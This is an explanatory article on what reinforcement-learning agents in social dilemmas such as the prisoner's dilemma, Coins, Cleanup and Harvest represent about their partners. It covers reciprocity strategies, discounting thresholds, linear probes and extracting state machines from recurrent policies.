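# What agents trained in social dilemmas represent about their partners: probing for reciprocity and others' welfare

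## The games, the agents and the question

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Artificial agents can learn to play such games by trial and error. Some learn to cooperate, to retaliate against players that defect, and to return to cooperation afterwards. Because the agents are neural networks, researchers can examine their internal workings to find out what they represent about their partners, meaning any other agents in the game, friendly or not. An agent might represent what a partner has done, what it is likely to do next, or how well it is doing.

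### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this shape a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners that gave the game its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* (the first number in each cell goes to the player on the left):

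| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

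When a game is repeated, a move can reward or punish what the partner did earlier. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) took this strategy as their model in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 14 (5 once and 1 nine times), while a constant cooperator earns 30. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is still stable, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that giving agents a memory makes a better outcome possible but does not remove this bad one.

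### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

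The policy is usually a neural network, and in many designs the same network also produces a value estimate: its own prediction of the discounted reward it will collect from now on. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained their agents with a method of this type, called actor-critic. After a short stretch of k steps the algorithm computes

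A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(end) − V(start),

where V is the value estimate. A positive A means that the stretch went better than the network had predicted, and the algorithm makes the actions taken there more probable. A negative A makes them less so. In the plain version of the method nothing in this formula refers to a partner. Other players are part of the surroundings, and what they do matters to training only through the agent's own reward.

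Many of the agents also have memory. A typical example is the standard agent in Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. It takes in an image of 88 by 88 pixels, passes it through several layers of processing, and feeds the result to a recurrent layer of 128 units, which combines it with information carried over from earlier steps. Two linear layers then use the output of those units, one to produce the policy and the other to produce the value estimate. The hidden state is the set of numbers inside such a network at a given moment, including whatever it carries forward as memory.

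The value estimate in this design is a weighted sum of 128 numbers in the hidden state, so a linear probe on those numbers will recover it. Such a probe will also partly recover anything correlated with the value estimate, which complicates claims about others' reward.

Memory also matters for the more basic reason that repaying cooperation depends on what the partner did earlier, which a single picture of the board does not show. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that agents playing their games from pixels without memory cannot sustain cooperation. Any agent that does sustain it must therefore hold some trace of its partner's conduct, though that trace need not take a form a psychologist would recognise.

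### Dilemmas played out over many moves

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperation in real dilemmas is a course of behaviour, often a matter of degree, which an agent has to learn to carry out. Their sequential social dilemma is a simulated world together with two sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. To test whether a world qualifies, the researchers play policies from the two sets against each other and average the rewards to get four numbers: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The world is a dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S, and if there is a motive to defect, which can be greed (T above R), fear (P above S) or both.

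The labels "cooperation" and "defection" are based on how agents behave. In Gathering, one of the two games in the 2017 paper, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Defection is measured by how often an agent fires. Agents fired more when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks also fired more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In the other game, Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder skill, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. How much an agent cooperates can therefore depend on how hard a behaviour is to learn, apart from anything the agent represents about its partner.

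Three later games recur throughout this field.

**Coins** has two players, each with a colour, on a small grid where coins of both colours appear. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever picks it up, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the pair loses a point overall. On Lerer and Peysakhovich's five-by-five board, two cooperators scored 68 each and two defectors scored 2 each. Their other figures imply about 109 for a defector facing a cooperator and about −56 for the cooperator, the same ordering as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game is still in use, but its form varies. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a three-by-three board with wrap-around edges and episodes of 16 steps, so raw scores from different papers are not comparable.

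**Cleanup** is a public goods problem. Apples worth 1 each grow in a field watered by a separate river. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents start each episode with the river just past that level, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward itself and keeps an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best by eating while others clean.

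**Harvest** requires restraint. Apples are again worth 1, and a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. With three or more apples within two squares, the chance of regrowth is 0.05 per step, an average wait of 20 steps. With one apple, it is 0.005, an average wait of 200 steps. With none, the patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. A lone player would leave the last apple in a patch until near the end, but a player among others has reason to take it before somebody else does.

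In both games, agents can fine each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself, so it may not see what a partner does. Cooperation is particularly hard to see in Harvest, because an agent that has spared an apple looks much like one that has not reached it yet.

To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues made some agents defect in Cleanup by removing their cleaning action, and made some agents cooperate in Harvest by barring them from picking in thin patches. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators rose. Their ordinary self-interested agents failed to reach good group outcomes in either game. Most agents that do cooperate in these games had something added to their training.

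### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that they fail to cooperate with anyone else. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, therefore tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules, with a background population of bots that the agents have never met. Agents may train in the substrate without limit. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, which may be the majority or a minority in the scenario. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, including variants of Coins, Cleanup and Harvest.

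Its scores need careful interpretation because researchers usually rescale them so that 0 marks the worst baseline agent and 1 the best. In Coins, the worst baseline moves at random and loses so heavily that every other agent appears to do well by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins. A later contest applied the same idea to agents built on language models, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few of them coped well across different settings and partners.

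### What a linear probe does

All of this concerns behaviour. To find out what a network represents, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's hidden state.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent in Coins keeps track of theft. She lets it play 1,000 games and saves its hidden state at ten moments in each. She labels each saved state 1 if the partner took one of the agent's coins in the last 20 steps, and 0 if not. She then trains a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the label is 1. She fits the weights on 800 of the games and tests the probe on the other 200. She splits the data by game because neighbouring moments in a game are nearly alike, and the probe should not be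 tested on near copies of its training data. If 70 per cent of the test labels are 0, a probe that always answers 0 is right 70 per cent of the time, so a score of 72 per cent would be almost no evidence that the hidden state contains information about theft, while 95 per cent would be good evidence.

For a quantity such as a partner's reward, the probe is a linear regression, usually scored by the share of variance it explains, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A variable is decodable when the probe beats a stated baseline. If the current picture already shows the theft, a probe trained on the picture alone is the fairer baseline. A decodable variable may still have no effect on what the agent does, so probes need controls and deliberate changes to the hidden state (interventions).

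### The question

An agent in Coins might leave its partner's coins alone until the partner takes one of the agent's, and then grab every coin in reach. It may hold a record, such as a running tally of thefts, or a forecast of how likely the partner is to go for its next coin. It may hold a welfare variable that tracks the partner's reward separately from its own, and react when the partner pulls ahead. Or it may represent none of these separately. A theft lowers the agent's expected reward, so its value estimate drops, and training may simply have tied grabbing to a low value estimate.

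A single theft can change all four variables at once, so they are often hard to tell apart in ordinary play. Specially designed situations work better, though they separate only the variables the experimenter thought of. For example, if the partner has a lucky run with coins of its own colour, its reward rises while its record stays clean. If a habitual thief is far from any coin it could steal, its bad record is unchanged but the forecast for its next few moves improves.

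Conditional cooperation may require very little, as one of Melting Pot's own bots shows. In Cleanup, it cleans the river whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and stops when they stop. This looks like reciprocity to the other players, and Agapiou and colleagues call the bot a reciprocator. But a hand-written rule switches its trained network between behaviours according to how many others are cleaning. The rule needs no history of any player, no prediction and no estimate of anyone's reward. In one scenario, five stricter bots, which wait for three cleaners, keep each other cleaning indefinitely after a single prompt from outside the group.

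Trained agents might be equally simple inside. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their agents obviously had no internal variables that directly matched the factors social psychologists use to explain cooperation, such as trust or social value orientation (how much weight a person gives to others' reward). Those networks were small and had no memory. Whether agents with memory have such variables is an open question until someone tests for them.

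People want to know what these agents represent about their partners because the agents learn without human language. If an agent that learned Cleanup from pixels and reward has a readable variable for fairness, it cannot have copied that variable from human writing, as a language model may have. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that if a dilemma can be resolved by inventing a concept of fairness and enforcing its norms, agents that can represent that concept have a reason to do so.

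That is a conjecture, and an agent's design can invalidate a test of it. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe a smoothed version of every player's reward at each step. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) receive a "social observation" that reflects what counts as contributing in Cleanup. If a probe finds others' rewards or contributions represented in agents like these, it may be detecting little more than what the agents were given as input.

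## How little a reciprocating player has to remember

A player can reward cooperation and punish defection with one bit of memory, an internal variable with two possible values. Several well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma need only one bit, though each uses it to store a different fact about the partner. An agent can also reciprocate without storing anything about the partner.

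### Three machines with two states each

A state machine is a strategy made up of a finite set of states, an action for each state, and rules for moving between them. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) defines these machines so that the next state can depend on both players' actions and on chance. The three machines below are simpler. Each has one state in which it cooperates (C) and one in which it defects (D), starts in C, and changes state based only on the partner's last action.

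Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the 1980s, according to the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects forever. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last action after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). A player earns 5 or 3 exactly when the partner cooperates, so Pavlov keeps its action when the partner cooperates and changes it when the partner defects. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported Pavlov's unexpected success in simulations of evolving populations.

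In state C, the machines follow the same rule, staying in C if the partner cooperates and moving to D if it defects. They differ in what moves them from D back to C.

| | In state D, partner cooperates | In state D, partner defects | What the state stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | move to C | stay in D | the partner's last action |
| **Grim trigger** | stay in D | stay in D | whether the partner has ever defected |
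| **Pavlov** | stay in D | move to C | whether the partner's defections number odd or even |

Suppose the partner plays C, D, C, D, D. The machines then play as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | D | D | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C | D |

Pavlov's row follows from counting the partner's defections. Before each of the six rounds, the count so far is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and Pavlov cooperates when it is even. Its state is the parity of that count, which the name "win-stay, lose-shift" does not suggest.

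Tit-for-tat and grim trigger first differ in round 4, after the partner has defected and then cooperated. Until a partner switches from defecting to cooperating, the two strategies are indistinguishable. Both always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, and both cooperate once and then defect forever against a partner that always defects. This also limits what probes can show. If every partner in the training data plays one action throughout, "defected last round" and "has ever defected" are the same label from round 2 onwards, so probes for the two will score equally well. The experimenter needs partners that defect and then cooperate to tell whether an agent remembers only the last move or any past defection.

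Pavlov can escape detection in another way, even though its partner's conduct fully determines every move it makes. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a player by two probabilities, one of cooperating after the partner cooperates and one of cooperating after the partner defects, and defines a degree of reciprocity that is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that ignores its partner. In a long game against a partner that tosses a fair coin each round, Pavlov cooperates half the time after either action, because the parity of many coin tosses is independent of the latest toss. Its measured reciprocity is therefore 0, and a probe that looked in Pavlov's bit for the partner's last action would do no better than chance.

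One bit of memory can also support strategies that a long list of recent moves cannot. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) examines strategies that depend on the partner's last *n* actions. Specifying one takes 2ⁿ probabilities, or 1,024 for ten rounds, yet no strategy of this kind can reproduce grim trigger or Pavlov. After a single defection followed by *n* cooperative moves, the list is the same as if the partner had never defected, whereas a bit that the player updates every round can record the defection indefinitely. A player with many partners needs a bit for each, or some public tally of their conduct. One-bit machines are small enough for researchers to look for them inside trained recurrent networks.

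### How patient the players have to be

Even if a player remembers enough to punish, whether the punishment deters anyone depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). A player that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

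3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when γ is at least 1/2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates an example below and above this threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67, while at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

Tit-for-tat punishes each defection for only one round, which allows a more profitable kind of cheating. A player can defect, cooperate during the punishment, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0, ... for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, so γ must be at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, alternating earns 7.81 and cooperating earns 7.5, so tit-for-tat fails to deter defection, although grim trigger would.

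With these payoffs, Pavlov's punishment is too mild to deter defection. When one of two Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Over those two rounds the defector earns 5 + γ instead of 3 + 3γ, which is more for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, it gets 5.9 instead of 5.7. Usui and Ueda (2021) show in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* that γ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, so Pavlov needs a game with less temptation to defect.

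Usui and Ueda applied a stricter test than the one above: a strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible last round, including rounds that would never occur if both players followed it. With two actions for each of four possible last rounds, there are 16 deterministic strategies to check. Only constant defection, grim trigger and Pavlov pass over a range of discount factors. Tit-for-tat fails because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. The player whose turn it is to retaliate gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on if it retaliates, and 3 every round if it forgives. Forgiving gives a higher total payoff whenever γ is above 2/3, which is also how patient a player must be for tit-for-tat to deter it from defecting.

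Q-learners are agents that estimate the future reward of every action in every situation and usually take the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to Pavlov, provided that its initial estimates are suitably optimistic, it explores rarely and the payoffs satisfy Pavlov's condition. Such an agent has no reason to settle on tit-for-tat, so a researcher who searches it for a stored copy of the partner's last action may be looking for the wrong variable.

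The thresholds are also a reason not to read too much into whether agents cooperate. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured the threshold of 1/2 rather than anything about the learning algorithm. Even a γ of 0.99, common in larger games, can be too low in effect, because it applies to each step. If a partner's retaliation takes 50 steps to begin to hurt, the discount over that delay is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With payoffs in the same proportions as 5, 3, 1 and 0, that would be above the threshold for grim trigger but below the one for tit-for-tat.

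### When the memory is somewhere else

The matrix game looks the same in every round, so a memoryless policy cooperates with the same probability whatever its partner did before. A partner that defects gains immediately and is not punished later. Two fixed memoryless policies are therefore stable only if both always defect.

Agents that are still learning can obscure this result. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners drifted in and out of cooperation in recurrent cycles. They had no memory of past play, so this cannot have been retaliation. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that for a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma, only the defecting outcome is stable in the long run if such learners keep exploring. But reaching that outcome can take a very long time, which in the paper's simulations grew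 super-exponentially with the discount factor. A high rate of cooperation during training is therefore poor evidence that the agents remember anything.

An agent also doesn't need memory to cooperate with a reciprocator. Garrido-Merchán treats tit-for-tat as a fixed opponent and computes the best reply. Tit-for-tat repeats the agent's last action, so that action is all the agent could usefully remember. At γ = 0.6 the best reply is to alternate between defection and cooperation, which requires the agent to remember its own last action. That action also perfectly predicts the partner's next one. At γ = 0.8 the best reply is to cooperate every time, which takes no memory. An agent trained only against tit-for-tat could therefore always cooperate and yet have no way to respond to a partner that defects.

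An agent that does reciprocate need not store the bit inside its network. Each of the three machines plays C in state C and D in state D, so its state is its own last action. If the network's input includes both players' last actions, it can follow any of the three strategies with no internal memory. Tit-for-tat cooperates if the partner cooperated, grim trigger if both players did, and Pavlov if the two actions were the same. The partner's last action alone is enough only for tit-for-tat. In the worked example, grim trigger plays C in round 2 and D in round 4, both times just after the partner cooperated, because its own last action was C in the first case and D in the second.

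Bertrand and colleagues trained a small neural network in this way, with two linear layers and the last pair of actions as input. It played against a random player for 500 iterations, then against itself, and reached Pavlov at around iteration 6,000. A probe could no doubt read the partner's last action from such a network, but only because that action is part of the input.

An experimenter can find out where an agent stores the bit by overriding one of its moves. Suppose a Pavlov agent and its partner are cooperating, and the experimenter forces the agent to defect for one round. If the agent reads its state from its own last action, it keeps defecting, because it has just defected while its partner cooperated. If it instead keeps a count of the partner's defections, the forced move doesn't change the count, and the agent returns to cooperation.

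*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that when mistakes are rare and the game is likely to continue, strategies that use both players' last actions promote cooperation better than strategies that use only the partner's. In other conditions, using only the partner's last action works better.

The world can also store information. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a particular other observation came earlier, such as a folded page corner that shows where a reader stopped. They prove that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history containing an artifact without losing information about what it will observe next.

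Martin and colleagues had a single agent look for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A linear agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path visible on the ground collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. A fading trail left by the agent itself also helped, though the effect was statistically significant at only one agent size. They measured capacity by the number of learnable weights and included no second player, so the results apply to social dilemmas only by analogy.

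The analogy is still useful because the standard games differ in what traces past actions leave. In Harvest, a bare patch shows that somebody took the last apple. In Cleanup, the level of waste in the river shows how much cleaning the group has done recently. In Coins, a stolen coin disappears. An agent in Harvest or Cleanup could therefore respond to the group's past conduct by observing its surroundings, while an agent in Coins has to remember it. The traces don't identify who was responsible, however, so an agent that retaliates against one particular neighbour needs more information than they provide.

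### Reciprocity from one's own rewards

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's own payoff reveals what the partner did. A tit-for-tat player could therefore cooperate if its last payoff was at least 3 and defect otherwise. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) extended this idea to games in which the agent cannot see its partner.

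Their agent has two policies, one cooperative and one selfish, and keeps a running average of its own reward. It compares the average with a threshold

threshold = (1 − α) × ρ(CC) + α × ρ(CD),

where ρ(CC) is the average reward it would earn if both players cooperated, ρ(CD) is what it would earn by cooperating with a defector, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. Above the threshold it follows the cooperative policy, and otherwise the selfish one.

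With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. Suppose an agent with this rule starts by cooperating and meets the earlier partner, which plays C, D, C, D, D. The agent's average reward after each round is 3, 1.5, 2.67, 2.25 and 2, so its first six moves are C, C, D, D, D, D. Grim trigger would make the same moves, but this agent has observed only its own rewards. The two strategies diverge only if the partner now starts to cooperate. Grim trigger would keep defecting, whereas this agent exploits the partner for two rounds, which raises its average to 2.86, and cooperates again in round 8.

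Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting position. If the partner cooperates, both players end up with the rewards of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent below its threshold, the partner ends up with no more than it would from mutual defection. For games of limited length, they replaced the fixed threshold with one that changes over time, computed by simulating games between two cooperators and between a cooperator and a defector.

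Their main test was a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so cooperation means leaving young fish for the partner. The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents selfishly and 50 to maximise the pair's joint reward, then drew policies from this pool for games of 1,000 steps.

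| Strategy | Reward against its own kind | Reward against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Always defect | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| Track own reward | 125 | −3 | 64 |

The reward-tracking agent did almost as well with a copy of itself as pure cooperators did with each other, lost very little to defectors, and was the only one of the three that made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. It also did well in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. Partners earned 3.3 more points by cooperating with it than by defecting, compared with 2.6 more for Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat, which estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each uncooperative action.

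The strategy fails when rewards are a noisy signal of how a partner behaved. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed Pong so that a player who concedes a point has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but a defector may now go unnoticed for a long time. In games of 1,000 steps, partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting against the reward-tracking agent than by cooperating, whereas they still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating with the version of tit-for-tat.

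An agent that judges partners by results also blames them for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by choosing one of two dice, one likely to produce an even split and the other an uneven one. The reward-tracking agent would punish a partner who chose the fair die and rolled badly. Human subjects in an earlier experiment by Cushman and colleagues also responded strongly to the roll, not just to the choice of die. The guarantees also assume that the partner wants reward for itself, so they don't generally protect against a partner that sets out to do damage.

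Peysakhovich and Lerer designed this rule by hand, so their experiments show that reciprocal behaviour is possible without a record of the partner's acts, but not that reinforcement learning would produce the rule. In Fishery the policy networks had no memory, and the running total was stored outside them. A probe on their hidden states could find nothing about the partner's past beyond what could be inferred from the current view of the lake. The agent also had no estimate of its partner's reward, so its willingness to return cooperation is not evidence of a welfare variable. An experimenter could identify such an agent by giving it a few extra fish that have nothing to do with the partner. The extra fish would make it more tolerant of defection, but would not affect an agent that kept a record of the partner's conduct.

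A reciprocator of this kind would have a use for its partner's reward in one situation, when some lasting, unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards. A low income no longer points to a defecting partner, because the cause may be something like a lake with few fish. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that the agent could then track the gap or the ratio between the two players' rewards. It would have to represent how well its partner was doing, but only as evidence of whether the partner was cheating.

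## Recurrent players of the prisoner's dilemma rewritten as state machines

A recurrent network that plays tit-for-tat may spread its one bit of memory over dozens of hidden units. To recover the two-state machine, researchers either sort the network's hidden states into a finite number of groups or observe how the network responds to chosen histories. Both methods work on small networks that learned a known machine by imitation. Researchers have published hardly any work of this kind on agents that learned the repeated prisoner's dilemma through reinforcement learning, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

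### Grouping the hidden states

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned trained policies into Moore machines, the kind of state machine described earlier. A recurrent policy already works much like one. At each step it combines its hidden state with the new observation to produce the next hidden state, which it uses to choose an action. But a hidden state of 32 real numbers almost never repeats exactly, so a list of the states would keep growing.

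Koul and colleagues first run the policy and save its hidden states. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on those states. The compressed version consists of a few units whose values the network rounds to −1, 0 or 1, so each hidden state gets a code such as (1, 0, −1, −1). The usual activation function for such units, tanh, is steepest at zero, which makes 0 hard to learn, so they use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at zero. They call this autoencoder a quantized bottleneck network.

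Next they insert the autoencoder into the policy's recurrent loop, so that everything the policy remembers has to pass through the code. If the policy plays worse, they train it further to match the original policy's action probabilities. When observations are images, a second autoencoder turns them into codes as well. The prisoner's dilemma would not need one, because the partner's move is already one of two symbols.

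Finally, they run the modified policy and record each code, the observation that followed and the next code. With p codes and q observations, this gives a table of p × q transitions. A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging codes that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow.

Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat, but its codes happen to distinguish the partner's last two moves:

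| Partner's last two moves | Network's next action | Next code if partner cooperates | Next code if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C, C | C, D |
| D, C | C | C, C | C, D |
| C, D | D | D, C | D, D |
| D, D | D | D, C | D, D |

The first two rows have the same action and the same successors, so the algorithm merges them. It merges the last two rows for the same reason, which leaves the two-state machine for tit-for-tat.

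Koul and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. With 16 units in the bottleneck, they recovered the smallest correct machine for six of the seven. The method did worst on the two grammars that require counting. One accepts a string if its numbers of 0s and 1s are both even, which takes four states. An 8-unit bottleneck left 115 states even after minimisation, while a 16-unit bottleneck gave the correct four. The other requires counting modulo 3, which takes three states, but the method left 11 or 12. Since Pavlov depends on whether the partner's defections number odd or even, a poor bottleneck might turn a two-state Pavlov player into a machine with many more.

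They also converted policies trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. One policy for Pong was reduced to three states and ten observation symbols with no loss of score. Each observation led to the same state whatever the current state was, so the policy did not use memory. Tit-for-tat has the same structure, so extracting a state machine from a recurrent tit-for-tat player would show that the player does not need its recurrence.

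In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the best converted one scored 423, because the autoencoder reconstructed some rare but important situations badly. For example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the converted policy failed to do so. Defection is similarly rare among agents that nearly always cooperate, but it distinguishes a reciprocator from an unconditional cooperator, so an experimenter would need to include plenty of defecting partners when collecting the hidden states.

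Scale is also a concern. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises an earlier extraction method because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Koul and colleagues list only the codes that occur. Their 64-unit bottleneck allows 3⁶⁴ codes, but Pong produced fewer than 400. The table therefore has no entries for situations absent from the sample.

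### Querying the network

The alternative is to learn the machine by querying the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns a machine through two kinds of query to a teacher, which here is the trained network. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string of symbols. An equivalence query proposes a whole machine and requests a string on which the machine and the network differ, if there is one.

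For a player of the prisoner's dilemma, the string would be the partner's moves so far, and "accept" would mean that the player cooperates next. The three two-state strategies respond the same way to an empty history, to C and to D. Only tit-for-tat cooperates after D then C, and only Pavlov cooperates after D then D. Membership queries on these five histories are therefore enough for L\* to propose the right machine.

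But those five answers don't rule out more complicated players. A network might copy its partner until the partner defects three times in a row, and then defect forever. L\* would first propose tit-for-tat, and only a history such as D, D, D, C would show that the network plays differently.

Finding such a history is the hard part, because no practical method can compare a machine with a network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough machine by dividing the network's hidden-state space into regions, starting with one. They look for a string on which the rough machine and the proposed one disagree, then run it through the network to see which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* uses the string to correct it, and if the rough machine is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process ends when the two machines agree or time runs out. Even if they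 agree, both could differ from the network.

On networks with a hidden size of 100, the method found the correct machine for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds, including the two that require counting. It recovered the exact intended language in 36 of 54 further tests with randomly generated machines. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the approach to transformers.

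The method works badly on networks that have learned untidy rules. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their method quickly found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After 400 seconds they had no usable machine, and a proposed machine with 134 states was barely better than chance. L\* also cannot tolerate noise, which is a problem for reinforcement learning agents because they usually sample their actions from a probability distribution. An experimenter could use the most probable action instead, but the extracted machine would then describe a slightly different player.

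Querying also does not show where a player stores its bit. The small network that Bertrand and colleagues trained to play Pavlov had no internal memory and read both players' last moves from its input, but L\* would still find a two-state machine if it could choose only the partner's moves. The experimenter would also have to set the player's own last move in the input, including to moves it had not made, to discover that the network itself has no state.

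### What a state in the machine means

Minimising a state machine preserves the policy's actions but can discard distinctions that matter for interpretation. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the minimal machines for Pong and Bowling merged states with different meanings. Frames from visibly different moments of play led to the same state, and the researchers had great difficulty working out that state's role.

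The tit-for-tat example has the same problem. Minimisation merged the state for a partner that has cooperated twice with the state for one that has just stopped defecting. The network's hidden state distinguishes the two, and a probe might decode the difference, but the minimal machine does not show it. Grim trigger's defecting state likewise covers both a partner that defected in the last round and one that has cooperated for the last fifty.

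Labeling a state "the partner defected" is risky because, in a tit-for-tat player, "the partner defected last round" and "this player will defect next" are always true at the same times. We therefore cannot tell from the state machine whether the network holds a record of its partner's move or only a plan for its own, and every network that plays the strategy must represent its next move somewhere. A player that defects only after its partner defects twice in a row would be a better test, because the partner's first defection changes the player's state without changing its next action.

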